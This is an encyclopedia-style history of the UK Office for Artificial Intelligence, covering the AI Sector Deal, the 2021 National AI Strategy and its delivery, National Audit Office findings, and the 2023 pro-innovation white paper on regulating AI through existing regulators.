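# The UK Office for Artificial Intelligence: from the National AI Strategy to DSIT and after

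## What the Office for AI was and how it was set up

The Office for Artificial Intelligence, or Office for AI, was a small team of civil servants that handled AI policy for the UK government from 2018 until February 2024, when the government dropped its name. It is best known for the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan, and the white paper of March 2023, in which ministers proposed how to regulate AI.

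For its first five years the Office was a "joint unit" of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Each British department has its own ministers, budget and staff, but AI concerned both of these, since DCMS handled digital policy and BEIS handled industry and science. The unit's officials worked on AI together and answered to ministers in both departments. Matt Hancock, a DCMS minister, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) that the aim was to be "joined up at the central Government level" and that civil servants "reporting directly to Ministers" would staff the unit.

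The Office had no legal powers of its own, so it could not fine a company, license a product or order another department to act. It could draft policy, brief ministers, publish guidance, help fund pilot projects and convene meetings. For anything else, it needed authority, and usually money, from others.

### From the Hall–Pesenti review to the Sector Deal

In March 2017 the government commissioned an independent review of how to grow the country's AI industry. Its leaders were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology arm of BenevolentAI. They published 18 recommendations on 15 October 2017. Pesenti summarised these as better access to data, more people with AI skills and wider uptake of the technology, according to the UK government press release *Industry-led review details plans to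 supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). The press release put the potential gain to the economy at £630 billion. The Office began as an instrument of this industrial policy, and regulation came later.

One recommendation was for an AI Council, a panel of experts from business and universities that would help coordinate the field. Ministers took up the idea in the Industrial Strategy of November 2017, which also made "AI and the data economy" one of four Grand Challenges, the broad areas in which the government wanted Britain to lead. (The others were clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society.) A new Office for AI would support the Council. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence complained that these announcements did not make clear how either body would be set up or how it might work.

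The UK government published its *Industrial Strategy Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* in April 2018. It was one of the first four sector deals, which were agreements between government and an industry to raise that industry's productivity. The deal included a package of "up to £0.95bn" from government, industry and universities. Up to £603m of this was newly allocated, and up to £342m, more than a third of the total, came from existing budgets. A further £250m for connected and autonomous vehicles was counted separately. By 2020 ministers had rounded the package up to a £1 billion partnership.

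The Office controlled very little of this money. The deal's research funding included £300m from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the public body that funds university research in those fields. The council was also to distribute the money for doctoral students. The UK government nonetheless described the Office as a "delivery body" and made it responsible for implementing the whole deal, along with the government's wider AI strategy. One of the Office's first jobs was to agree an implementation plan for each section, "including agreed success metrics".

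The AI Council was supposed to oversee the deal, and the Office had to report to it regularly. But the Office was also the Council's secretariat, so the Council got its information from the body it was scrutinising. Ministers were to hold "challenge sessions" on progress, and the central Industrial Strategy team was to press the Office on its timetable and metrics, which would have provided an outside check.

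The deal's timetable scheduled the Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but that June ministers were still considering who should sit on it. The Council first met formally on 9 September 2019, according to a letter to the Lords from the science minister, Solloway (2020), and had not met formally again by the time of her letter in August 2020. Pesenti had told peers he pictured a Council that reported every year on the country's progress against agreed metrics.

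### The first year's results

The government published its own account of the deal's first year in May 2019, as the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019). It claimed "significant progress", and listed:

- 16 new centres for doctoral training, which would produce 1,000 PhDs over five years
- a fellowship scheme for leading researchers, and the first industry-funded Masters places
- £50m for five centres applying AI to medical imaging and pathology
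- a review of AI in the public sector by the consultancy Faculty
- three pilots of "data trusts"

Nearly all of these are activities or announcements. Neither the first 200 doctoral students nor the first Masters intake had started yet. The outcomes that the UK government cited were poor evidence for the deal. It reported that venture capital investment in British AI had risen almost sixfold over five years, but the deal had existed for only one of those years. The review does not include the success metrics that the Office was supposed to agree.

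Companies and public bodies often hold data that others could use to build AI systems, but they worry about privacy, competitors and the law. A data trust is meant to address these concerns by letting an independent steward decide who may use the data and for what. The steward has a binding duty to the people the trust is supposed to benefit. Solloway described data trusts as the Hall–Pesenti review's primary recommendation. The Office and Innovate UK, the government's innovation funding agency, paid for three pilots with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation. The pilots dealt with public services in the London borough of Greenwich, food waste and the illegal wildlife trade.

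The one-year review reported huge demand for the idea and listed benefits that data trusts "could" bring, but the pilots covered only scoping and design. The institute's legal work concluded, as Solloway told the Lords the following year, that trust law was the wrong legal structure for a data trust and that a company or a set of contracts would work better. That was a worthwhile finding for a pilot, but it fell short of the working system for sharing data that the review had proposed, and the Lords were still asking for faster progress at the end of 2020.

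The work on skills went better. By October 2020 ministers could cite 2,500 places on conversion courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects, with up to 1,000 government-funded scholarships. The Office also produced guidance for public servants. In 2019 the Office and the Government Digital Service, which builds and sets standards for the government's online services, published a guide to using AI in the public sector. The Office also worked with the World Economic Forum on guidelines for buying AI.

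### The Council, the Centre and the Turing Institute

Three other bodies occupied the same ground, and the difference between them was not obvious even to people in the field.

The AI Council, chaired by Tabitha Goldstaub, gave outside advice. Hall was its "skills champion". Like the Office, it had no basis in statute. Solloway defended its thin record of meetings by pointing to its working groups, which had drawn about 500 responses from people who wanted to take part, and argued that the groups saved each department from setting up its own AI council. The Council's most consequential act was its Roadmap of early 2021, which called for a national AI strategy.

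The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised the government on the ethics and governance of data and AI. Hancock said it "will not be a regulatory body", but he cited as his model the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which Parliament created by statute. The government's January 2018 advertisement for the Centre's first chair said the Centre would also get a statutory footing in due course, and the Lords warned ministers against creating a regulator by accident. The Centre did not become a regulator. It had £9m of funding and published reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms. By February 2024 it was a directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over AI policy a year earlier. There it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, losing the word "ethics" from its title. The new name would "more accurately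 reflect its mission", according to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). That mission was now to develop tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

The Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science, did research. Hall and Pesenti recommended that it also become the national institute for AI. When the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked Pesenti why, he said that Turing's name was too good to pass over and that "You are not going to create a new institute that is Turing II." He also reported scepticism in industry about the institute's ability to deliver. Hancock said the ethics work went elsewhere because the institute was to take sponsorship from companies and do research for them, and he did not want the same organisation deciding what those companies ought to be allowed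 to do.

The Turing Institute was meant to do the research, the Centre and the Council to advise, and the Office to turn the advice into policy. The division was sensible, but the roles overlapped in practice. For example, the institute wrote the ethics guidance that the Office and the Government Digital Service issued in 2019, and nearly all of these bodies worked on data trusts. Coordination depended a good deal on overlapping membership, with two of the Centre's board members and the head of the Turing Institute sitting on the Council.

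### Heads and ministers

The government appointed Sana Khareghani, a computer scientist and civil servant, as the Office's first head in 2018. Research Professional News reported that she would draw up the deal's implementation plans and decide how to measure progress on each. She had worked as a software engineer and a management consultant, and she led the team through the publication of the National AI Strategy, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani*. The joint structure seems to have extended to the Office's leadership, at least for a time. In October 2020 Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' AI inquiry, addressed Lorna Gratton, a DCMS director, as the Office's "co-head". Gratton had taken over from Gila Sacks that May.

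By 2023 the head of the Office was Sam Cannicott, who had come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He was a deputy director in DSIT, a senior rank but not near the top of a department. According to his Centre for Science and Policy profile, he also covered wider digital regulation, and his team helped to establish a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

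Ministers changed more often. Hancock and Greg Clark, the secretaries of state for DCMS and BEIS, put their names to the Sector Deal. Two months later their junior ministers, Sam Gyimah at BEIS and Margot James at DCMS, answered the Lords on AI. By 2020 Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage held those roles. The number of people who worked under them is hard to establish. Gyimah and James (2018) wrote of "a rapidly growing team" but gave no number.

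### The Lords and the problem of coordination

In its April 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence welcomed the government's enthusiasm but feared that the new institutions would overlap and conflict. It recommended that the Office coordinate them and write a national policy framework for AI. The new bodies would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter, and the Office's own programme would be open to public scrutiny. The committee also asked which Cabinet member was responsible for AI policy and called for an annual report to Parliament on progress.

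The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*, published in June 2018, was evasive about the coordination proposals. It grouped them with two proposals about the Turing Institute, then followed with three paragraphs about the institute. It reported that the institute agreed coordination was vital and would be glad to support the Office in it. The response did not address the quarterly agreements or the question about the Cabinet. On annual reports to Parliament, it said the Office's duties would depend on decisions the government had yet to take.

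Two years on, ministers said the Office's role was to coordinate AI policy across government, but it is less clear how well it did so. At a hearing in October 2020, published as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), Solloway told peers that she had asked for a grid of responsibilities "because I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". On her grid, the Office held the central policy expertise, while the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service handled the use of AI within government. Gratton said the Office had at least given colleagues a focal point for advice.

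Dinenage went further and called the spread of responsibilities a strength. She argued that if one minister owned AI, other departments would lose interest in it. As a health minister, she had inherited a strategy for carers that left out children at school and people on benefits, because only the health department had written it. That is a fair point about policy that cuts across departments, but her remedy was to bring seven ministers together to sign a single document. Doing so takes someone with the standing to call them in, which a team of officials in a joint unit did not have.

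The Lords reached much the same conclusion. "There must be more and better coordination, and it must start at the top," Clement-Jones said when their follow-up report came out on 18 December 2020, according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). Peers commended the government for the range of advisory bodies it had set up, but this time they wanted coordination to come from above the Office. They asked for a Cabinet committee whose first task would be to commission a five-year AI strategy and consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

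Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the committee's recommendations. *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2021, confirmed that responsibility for AI policy was split between ministers in DCMS and BEIS, with the Cabinet Office in charge of AI within government, and presented this arrangement as an advantage. The law firm Slaughter and May called the reply "non-committal" in *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*. On a national AI strategy, ministers said only that they were considering the AI Council's recommendation to write one, and that any strategy would cover governance, including at Cabinet committee level.

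## The 2021 National AI Strategy and how it was delivered

The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations. Its central request was for a national AI strategy that would scale up investment "for a decade and beyond". The Council drew on its own members and more than 100 other experts, and grouped its advice under research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI across the economy. About a month later, in February, ministers told the Lords that they were considering a national AI strategy.

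Most of the advice was to "double down" on what the government was already funding. The Council wanted a ten-year programme of fellowships, doctorates and Masters places. It also wanted secure long-term funding for the Alan Turing Institute, but complained that the institute's membership model shut out excellent research teams around the country. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. The Council accepted that Britain could not do everything at once and wanted a strategy partly to set priorities and dates.

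Sana Khareghani's team at the Office for AI had about eight months to produce a national AI strategy. While the Office drafted it, the AI Council consulted the field and ran a survey with the Turing Institute, in which 81% of respondents reported significant barriers to hiring and keeping top AI talent. Ministers published the *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021.

### What ministers promised

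The National AI Strategy aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower" within ten years. It had three pillars: investing in the long-term needs of the field, spreading the benefits to all sectors and regions, and governing AI effectively. Ministers listed 29 actions under these pillars. They reported £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014 but set no overall budget for the decade ahead.

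Many of the actions had deadlines, so they can be checked. Ministers gave their own account of progress ten months later in the UK government's *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022), which they intended to update every year. The table compares some of these actions with the progress reported in that plan.

| Pillar | Commitment | Promised for | Position in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term investment | Framework for making data more available | Autumn 2021 | Published |
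| Long-term investment | Report on the country's computing needs | By September 2022 | Review under way |
| Long-term investment | Report on funding for AI companies | Autumn 2022 | Not yet due |
| All sectors and regions | Consultation on AI, copyright and patents | End of 2021 | Finished, with proposals |
| All sectors and regions | Defence AI strategy | December 2021 | Published |
| All sectors and regions | AI strategy for health and social care | Early 2022 | Not mentioned |
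| Governance | Roadmap for AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) | December 2021 | Published |
| Governance | Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | By September 2022 | Announced |
| Governance | White paper on regulation | Early 2022 | Put back to late 2022 |

This is a respectable record for paperwork, although the white paper slipped again, to March 2023. But seven of the ten actions due within three months were to publish something or consult on it, which a department can do on time without changing anything for companies or patients.

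### Long-term risk and "Future Proof"

Most of the Strategy was about growth, but near the end the UK government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and it is non-aligned if its goals conflict with human ones. Ministers said their first concern was existing systems, but they also gave the Office the job of coordinating how government assessed long-term AI safety. They promised to work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The Strategy was published more than a year before ChatGPT, when few governments mentioned such risks in an industrial plan.

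A think tank had been asking for something very similar. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, published a report by Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), *Future Proof*, with advice for the government's "upcoming AI strategy". Among its costed proposals were:

- £600,000 a year for tracking progress in AI
- £1.5 million a year for a scheme to bring technical AI experts into government
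- £35 million a year for a pool of computing power, free to researchers working on AI safety and other socially useful projects

Three months later, ministers promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". They also said the work on long-term risk would include evaluating technical expertise in government and "the value of research infrastructure". The overlap is close enough that some influence seems likely.

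This resemblance does not show that the Strategy drew on *Future Proof*, which it does not name. Its footnotes on this subject cite Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a magazine article and a paper from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The AI Council had separately urged ministers to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. The Strategy also left out some of the think tank's requests, such as a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the Strategy in a joint statement, saying the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its responsibility to anticipate these risks.

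It is harder to find what the Office did next about the safety assessment and the work on catastrophic risk. The July 2022 Action Plan reported no progress on either.

### How delivery worked

The UK government made the Office "responsible for overall delivery of the strategy", but other bodies owned most of the actions. The Ministry of Defence wrote the defence strategy, the Intellectual Property Office ran the copyright consultation, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, was to run a new national research programme. These bodies used their own budgets or got new money from the Treasury. The Office followed their progress, at first through a cross-government delivery group. It could press a department that fell behind, but could not move the money elsewhere. It also commissioned research on the AI labour market and on how companies adopt AI.

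Measurement was therefore important, but it was the weakest part of the plan. Ministers had promised "detailed and measurable plans" before the end of 2021, and a set of quantitative indicators at regular intervals, so that the public could hold them to account. In July 2022 the government was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and collecting baseline data on the size of the AI sector. The Sector Deal had also promised success metrics in 2018, but its one-year review did not include them.

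Four of the programmes show how much depended on the other bodies.

**Skills.** The Office's research had found more than 110,000 British vacancies in AI and data science in 2020, and half the firms surveyed said a lack of suitable candidates had affected their business plans. The main response was the conversion courses funded by the Office for Students, England's universities regulator. Over 1,200 students enrolled in the first year. More than 40% were women, a quarter were Black, 15% were disabled, and 70% were on courses based outside London and the South East. About 22%, or roughly 260 students, had scholarships.

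Those are good figures for an industry in which, according to the same research, over half of firms had no women in their AI teams. The intake was still equal to only about 1% of the year's vacancies. Enrolment figures also don't show how many students went on to work in AI, which was the purpose of the courses. The government decided to expand the scheme, and by July 2022 it had announced up to 2,000 more scholarships. It wanted companies to share the cost, and the Office for Students set up a broker between them and the universities.

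The £46 million Turing AI Fellowships were meant to attract and keep leading researchers. The Office could make the case for more fellows, but the Treasury decided whether to pay for them. The Treasury found money to double the number of "world-leading researcher" fellows, and in July 2022 the government listed a second wave among its plans for the coming year.

Technical standards are specifications, usually voluntary, that experts agree on through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They can cover, for example, how to test a system's accuracy or how a company should manage its use of AI. The British government liked them because they could bring some consistency without new legislation. Britain was already leading four AI projects at ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, but it wanted more of its companies and researchers to take part.

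The AI Standards Hub was supposed to help them do so. DCMS and the Office announced the pilot, and the Turing Institute led it with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The Office delivered the Hub it had promised, which opened in October 2022. It is less clear whether the Hub gave Britain more influence, since it can train and coordinate people but the standards bodies decide by consensus among many countries.

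**Computing power.** Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips running for weeks or months. According to an OpenAI analysis included in the Strategy, the computing power behind leading results had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012. The government's evidence suggested that Britain was behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Ministers promised that the Office and UKRI would study what the country needed, but did not promise a supercomputer.

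By July 2022 the study had grown into the Future of Compute review, which DCMS launched. The Turing Institute led an evidence review for it, with UKRI's support. The Future of Compute review was published in March 2023 and recommended a dedicated national computing resource for AI research. OpenAI and three research groups, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, then published a joint response that called the review a missed opportunity. The proposed resource became the AI Research Resource, which combines the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol with a smaller machine, Dawn, in Cambridge.

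Isambard-AI formally opened in July 2025, and the UK government announced that the resource was "fully up and running". The government says AI computing capacity grew tenfold, from 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and its target for 2030 is 420. In a progress report on a later plan, the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers set aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity and scheduled a sixfold expansion of the Cambridge site for spring 2026. Isambard-AI supported more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs*.

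This is the largest concrete result of the four, and researchers are using it. How much credit the Office deserves is debatable. The Office helped put computing power on the agenda in 2021, but the machine opened nearly four years later, well over a year after the Office had lost its name, and later ministers had to find the money.

Developers train AI systems on huge collections of text, images and music, and making copies for that purpose can infringe copyright. British law has an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of such material), but only for non-commercial research. For commercial work, a company needs permission or another defence.

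The Intellectual Property Office kept to its timetable, consulting and then proposing in mid-2022 to extend the copyright exception for text and data mining to any purpose, including commercial use. Anyone with lawful access to a work could have mined it, and rights holders could not have opted out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected strongly because they would have lost the chance to charge for licences, and ministers abandoned the proposal in early 2023. By January 2026 the government was trying out a market for licences. Twelve cultural institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, were piloting a "Creative Content Exchange" to sell access to their digitised collections.

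The 2022 Action Plan lists the copyright work as delivered because the commitment was to consult, but the consultation left developers who wanted to train commercial models in Britain no better off.

### Guidance for officials and work abroad

The Office was more directly involved in guidance for the public sector. The government worked with the Turing Institute on an update to the 2019 ethics guide, with interactive workbooks to help officials apply the advice to real projects. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates contracts for public bodies, used the guidelines for buying AI to design a purchasing system in which suppliers had to commit to bidding only where they could meet both the ethical and the technical demands of a contract. It later renewed the system until November 2023. But take-up of the guidance was a weakness. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog,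 reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that some public bodies found the range of guidance hard to navigate and did not know where to go for a definitive view. A separate Cabinet Office standard for disclosing public bodies' algorithms was "not widely used", and in February 2024 the government said it would make the standard compulsory for departments.

Abroad, the government contributed to the OECD's expert network on trustworthy AI and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that shares research on the subject. BEIS and the Office put £1 million into the Partnership's work on data justice, which the Turing Institute carried out with 12 pilot partners in low- and middle-income countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was considering a legal framework for AI, and the Strategy committed Britain to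 shaping it and to preventing "divergence and friction" between partners. Britain signed the resulting treaty in September 2024. Official accounts of these talks usually credit "the UK", so the Office's contribution is difficult to separate from that of diplomats and other departments.

### The National Audit Office report

In March 2024, the National Audit Office reported that the government had lacked "a coherent plan" to support one of the Strategy's aims, that the public sector should set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. Responsibility was spread across many bodies, and nobody had drawn up an implementation plan or performance measures, or made clear who was accountable. The National Audit Office also found that the July 2022 Action Plan summarised activity but set no outcome measures for this aim.

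The government disbanded the Office's cross-government delivery group in March 2022, six months after publishing the Strategy and four months before the Action Plan. DSIT set up a replacement, the AI Directors' Policy Board, only in October 2023. For 19 months, a ten-year plan that relied on other departments had no dedicated board of this kind to bring them together. The Lords had warned of similar coordination problems in 2018 and 2020.

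In autumn 2023 the auditors surveyed 89 government bodies, and 87 replied. Of these:

- 32 bodies, or 37%, had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them
- another 37% were testing or planning it
- 21% had an AI strategy, and a further 61% planned to write one
- 70% said that difficulty in recruiting or keeping skilled staff was a barrier

The typical body using AI had one or two applications. The count left out simple automation, built-in tools such as spam filters, and officials' own use of public chatbots, so actual use was probably wider. Only 15 of the 32 bodies with deployed AI said they always or usually identified uses at an organisational level before deployment, so in some cases management may have learned about a system after it was running.

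The 37% figure does not measure how well the Strategy worked. There was no comparable figure for 2021, so we cannot tell from the survey whether use had risen at all, or whether the Strategy caused any rise. The Cabinet Office was also responsible for some of the failings. It led on the use of AI within government and had still not agreed with DSIT which of them was accountable for a new adoption strategy. The auditors examined public services but not the regulation of AI or its use in the wider economy, where the Office did most of its work.

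## The 2023 white paper and regulation through existing regulators

In 2022 Britain had no law specifically for AI, but many older laws applied to it. For example, data protection law covered systems that handled personal information, and equality law covered systems that discriminated. The National AI Strategy had promised a white paper on regulation, and the Office for AI led the work on it.

Ministers set out their early thinking on 18 July 2022, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. They saw four problems with existing regulation: companies found it hard to tell how the law applied to AI, regulators' responsibilities overlapped, some risks might fall into gaps between regulators, and regulators' powers differed. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can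 fine organisations that break it, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has no such power when it enforces equality law.

DCMS proposed six principles, which existing regulators would interpret in their own fields. Regulators would focus on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and try guidance or voluntary measures first. More than 130 organisations and individuals commented. Most liked the flexibility, but many wanted stronger central coordination, and some doubted that anyone could enforce principles without legal force.

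### How the scheme was supposed to work

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its full proposals on 29 March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than by a list of technologies. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data that people often can't easily see, and they may do things their programmers did not foresee, so their results can be hard to explain. Autonomous systems make decisions without a person's continuing control, so it can be hard to say who is responsible.

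Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, counted as AI because they have both characteristics, and any future technology with both would count too. DCMS had rejected the EU's more fixed definition as a poor fit. It had also decided against leaving the term undefined, because the courts might then settle its meaning case by case. The compromise let each regulator write a more detailed definition for its own sector, but this meant regulators could disagree about what counted as AI.

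Regulators would then look at how people used a system. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Whatever the use, regulators were to apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** a system should work reliably, and its operators should keep checking for risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when and why an organisation is using AI, and be able to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
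- **Fairness:** a system should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision, where appropriate.

DSIT had merged two of the six earlier principles, those on safety and security. In 2022 ministers wrote that legal liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", but by 2023 they thought it too soon to decide how to divide liability among the companies that build, sell and use a system. The fifth principle was weaker than it sounds, since the scheme created no new rights or routes to redress.

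Regulators would apply the principles mostly by issuing guidance, jointly where their fields overlapped, and by using their existing powers. Central government would carry out what DSIT called central functions. Officials would maintain a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and check whether regulators were interpreting the principles in conflicting ways. They would also evaluate the whole scheme, help companies navigate it, educate the public and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. DSIT left open whether an independent body should eventually take over these functions.

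DSIT argued against creating a single AI regulator, saying that existing regulators understood the risks in their own fields and that a new body would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with them. This is persuasive for specialised tools, since a medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a general AI agency would, but less so for general-purpose models. DSIT admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, yet it called specific action on them premature.

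The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts legal duties on companies that make or use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In *UK Government sets out proposals for a new AI Rulebook* (2022), the law firm CMS contrasted the EU's plan for a central national regulatory body with Britain's reliance on many regulators.

### A worked example: screening job applications

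*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's reply to the white paper consultation, uses the example of an accountancy firm that buys a tool to shortlist candidates from their application forms. If the tool rejects a woman who is clearly well qualified, several people could act.

| Who could act | Main law | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Equality Act 2010 | Cannot issue fines |
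| ICO | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Can fine, but only for misuse of personal data |
| Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate | Employment Agencies Act 1973 | Covers recruitment agencies, not a firm hiring its own staff |
| The candidate | Equality Act 2010 | Has to suspect discrimination and bring a claim |

Companies further up the supply chain are harder to hold liable. In the government's example, a British supplier built the tool on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. The law usually holds the last company in the chain liable, here the accountancy firm. Equality law reaches the supplier only in limited circumstances, such as when it acts as the firm's agent. A negligence claim against the supplier might succeed, but only if it owed the candidate a duty of care. It was unclear whether anyone had the power to act against the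 foreign developer for the discrimination, although that company was best placed to fix the model.

In 2023 DSIT had proposed joint guidance as the solution for a similar fictional company. The government would encourage the EHRC, the ICO and the employment agency inspectorate to explain how to check a tool for bias, what to tell candidates and how to let them challenge a decision. The guidance would help a careful employer, but no regulator was obliged to write it, and it could not by itself make a foreign developer retrain its model.

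Existing law did cover some uses of AI. The ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations to the suppliers. The scheme worked here roughly as ministers had hoped, but it did so because the ICO already had a law to enforce and the staff to conduct audits.

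### The missing duty

The principles had no legal force. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering them, and a regulator can't set aside the duties Parliament has given it when a minister asks it to consider something else.

DSIT therefore expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator under such a duty has to show that it has taken the principles into account, but may still conclude that its sector needs no action. Ministers would drop the proposed duty if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it.

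The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's planned laws, included no AI bill. On 13 December Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and had put his name to the Sector Deal as business secretary, questioned Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, about this. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the exchange.

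Clark asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators already had to obey legislation, and then that the duty was only one of the things people might want in a bill. Clark pointed out that it was the one the government had said it would need. "Yes, eventually we will have to get to that point," Donelan said, but she thought it would be "very peculiar" to legislate for that alone. She said that timing was the important thing, and that the white paper had not promised a law within that Parliament.

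She argued that Britain should wait because passing a law takes about a year, while the next AI models would arrive within six months. She wanted to understand their risks first, and she warned that the EU's Act could stifle innovation. These are reasonable arguments about a law on advanced models, but they do not address Clark's bill, which would have bound regulators rather than companies. Ministers could have asked regulators to consider fairness without knowing what the next model could do.

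The consultation responses contained a better argument for delay. Most respondents thought a statutory duty to have due regard to the AI principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, but nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out, which the duty itself would not provide. Others feared that introducing the duty too quickly would disrupt regulation.

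Clark's committee had also asked for an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers. Donelan said the government had "not done it as formally" as that, because AI was changing so fast that a single analysis would soon be out of date. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, said officials were going through the regulators systematically and that most already had the legal powers they needed. She would not commit to publishing the results.

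### The February 2024 response

DSIT had promised to respond to the consultation within six months of the white paper, but took more than ten, publishing its response on 6 February 2024. The department had received 409 written submissions. Just over half of respondents agreed that the principles, if regulators implemented them well, would cover the main risks, but most thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress.

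The government offered regulators £10 million to develop skills and tools. It asked 14 bodies to publish their approach to AI by 30 April, including an assessment of the risks in their sectors, their current skills and their plans for the next year. Split equally among those 14, the money would have come to about £700,000 each. Its likely effect is hard to judge, partly because the government didn't know what regulators were already spending on AI. In an undated parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, DSIT said it could not separate AI from the other work of the regulators it sponsored, which included the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom.

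DSIT used the employment agency inspectorate as an example of how the scheme would work in recruitment, but did not include it among the 14 bodies it later asked for a plan.

Ministers said they still preferred not to introduce the statutory duty for now and would keep the matter under review. Their position changed more on the most capable general-purpose models. DSIT reasoned that a flaw in one such model could cause harm in healthcare and recruitment at the same time, and that the organisations using it might be unable to find or fix the flaw. Regulating each use separately could therefore leave the developer unaccountable. The government had called action on these models premature ten months earlier, but it now made a case for binding rules on the few companies that build them.

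Officials thought the threshold for applying the rules could combine the computing power used to train a model with tests of what it could do. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks or meet corporate governance standards. In the meantime, the government relied on voluntary commitments and on testing by the new AI Safety Institute.

Ministers also said they would legislate only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures properly, and if they found that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to be confident that new rules would reduce those risks significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. These tests were demanding, and ministers had no deadline for applying them.

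### The critics and the government's replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator clearly responsible for applying the principles. It called for a statutory duty, more money for regulators and an ombudsman to help people who had been harmed. It also warned that a data protection bill then before Parliament would weaken safeguards the scheme depended on.

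The February 2024 response met some of these points. Ministers provided money and promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, but they did not offer an ombudsman or a date for the duty. They defended the data bill by saying that the existing rules on automated decisions were confusing. They said the bill would allow more such decisions, but people could still contest them or ask for a human to intervene. Under the bill, the rejected job candidate would have kept a right to complain, but the employer could have automated the decision more easily.

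Clark's committee accepted the use of existing regulators in its interim report of August 2023, but called for a tightly focused AI bill that autumn because it feared Britain would otherwise fall behind the EU. Donelan's refusal in December in effect answered for the government. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" and said the next government should be ready to legislate. The general election that July left the formal reply to Labour ministers.

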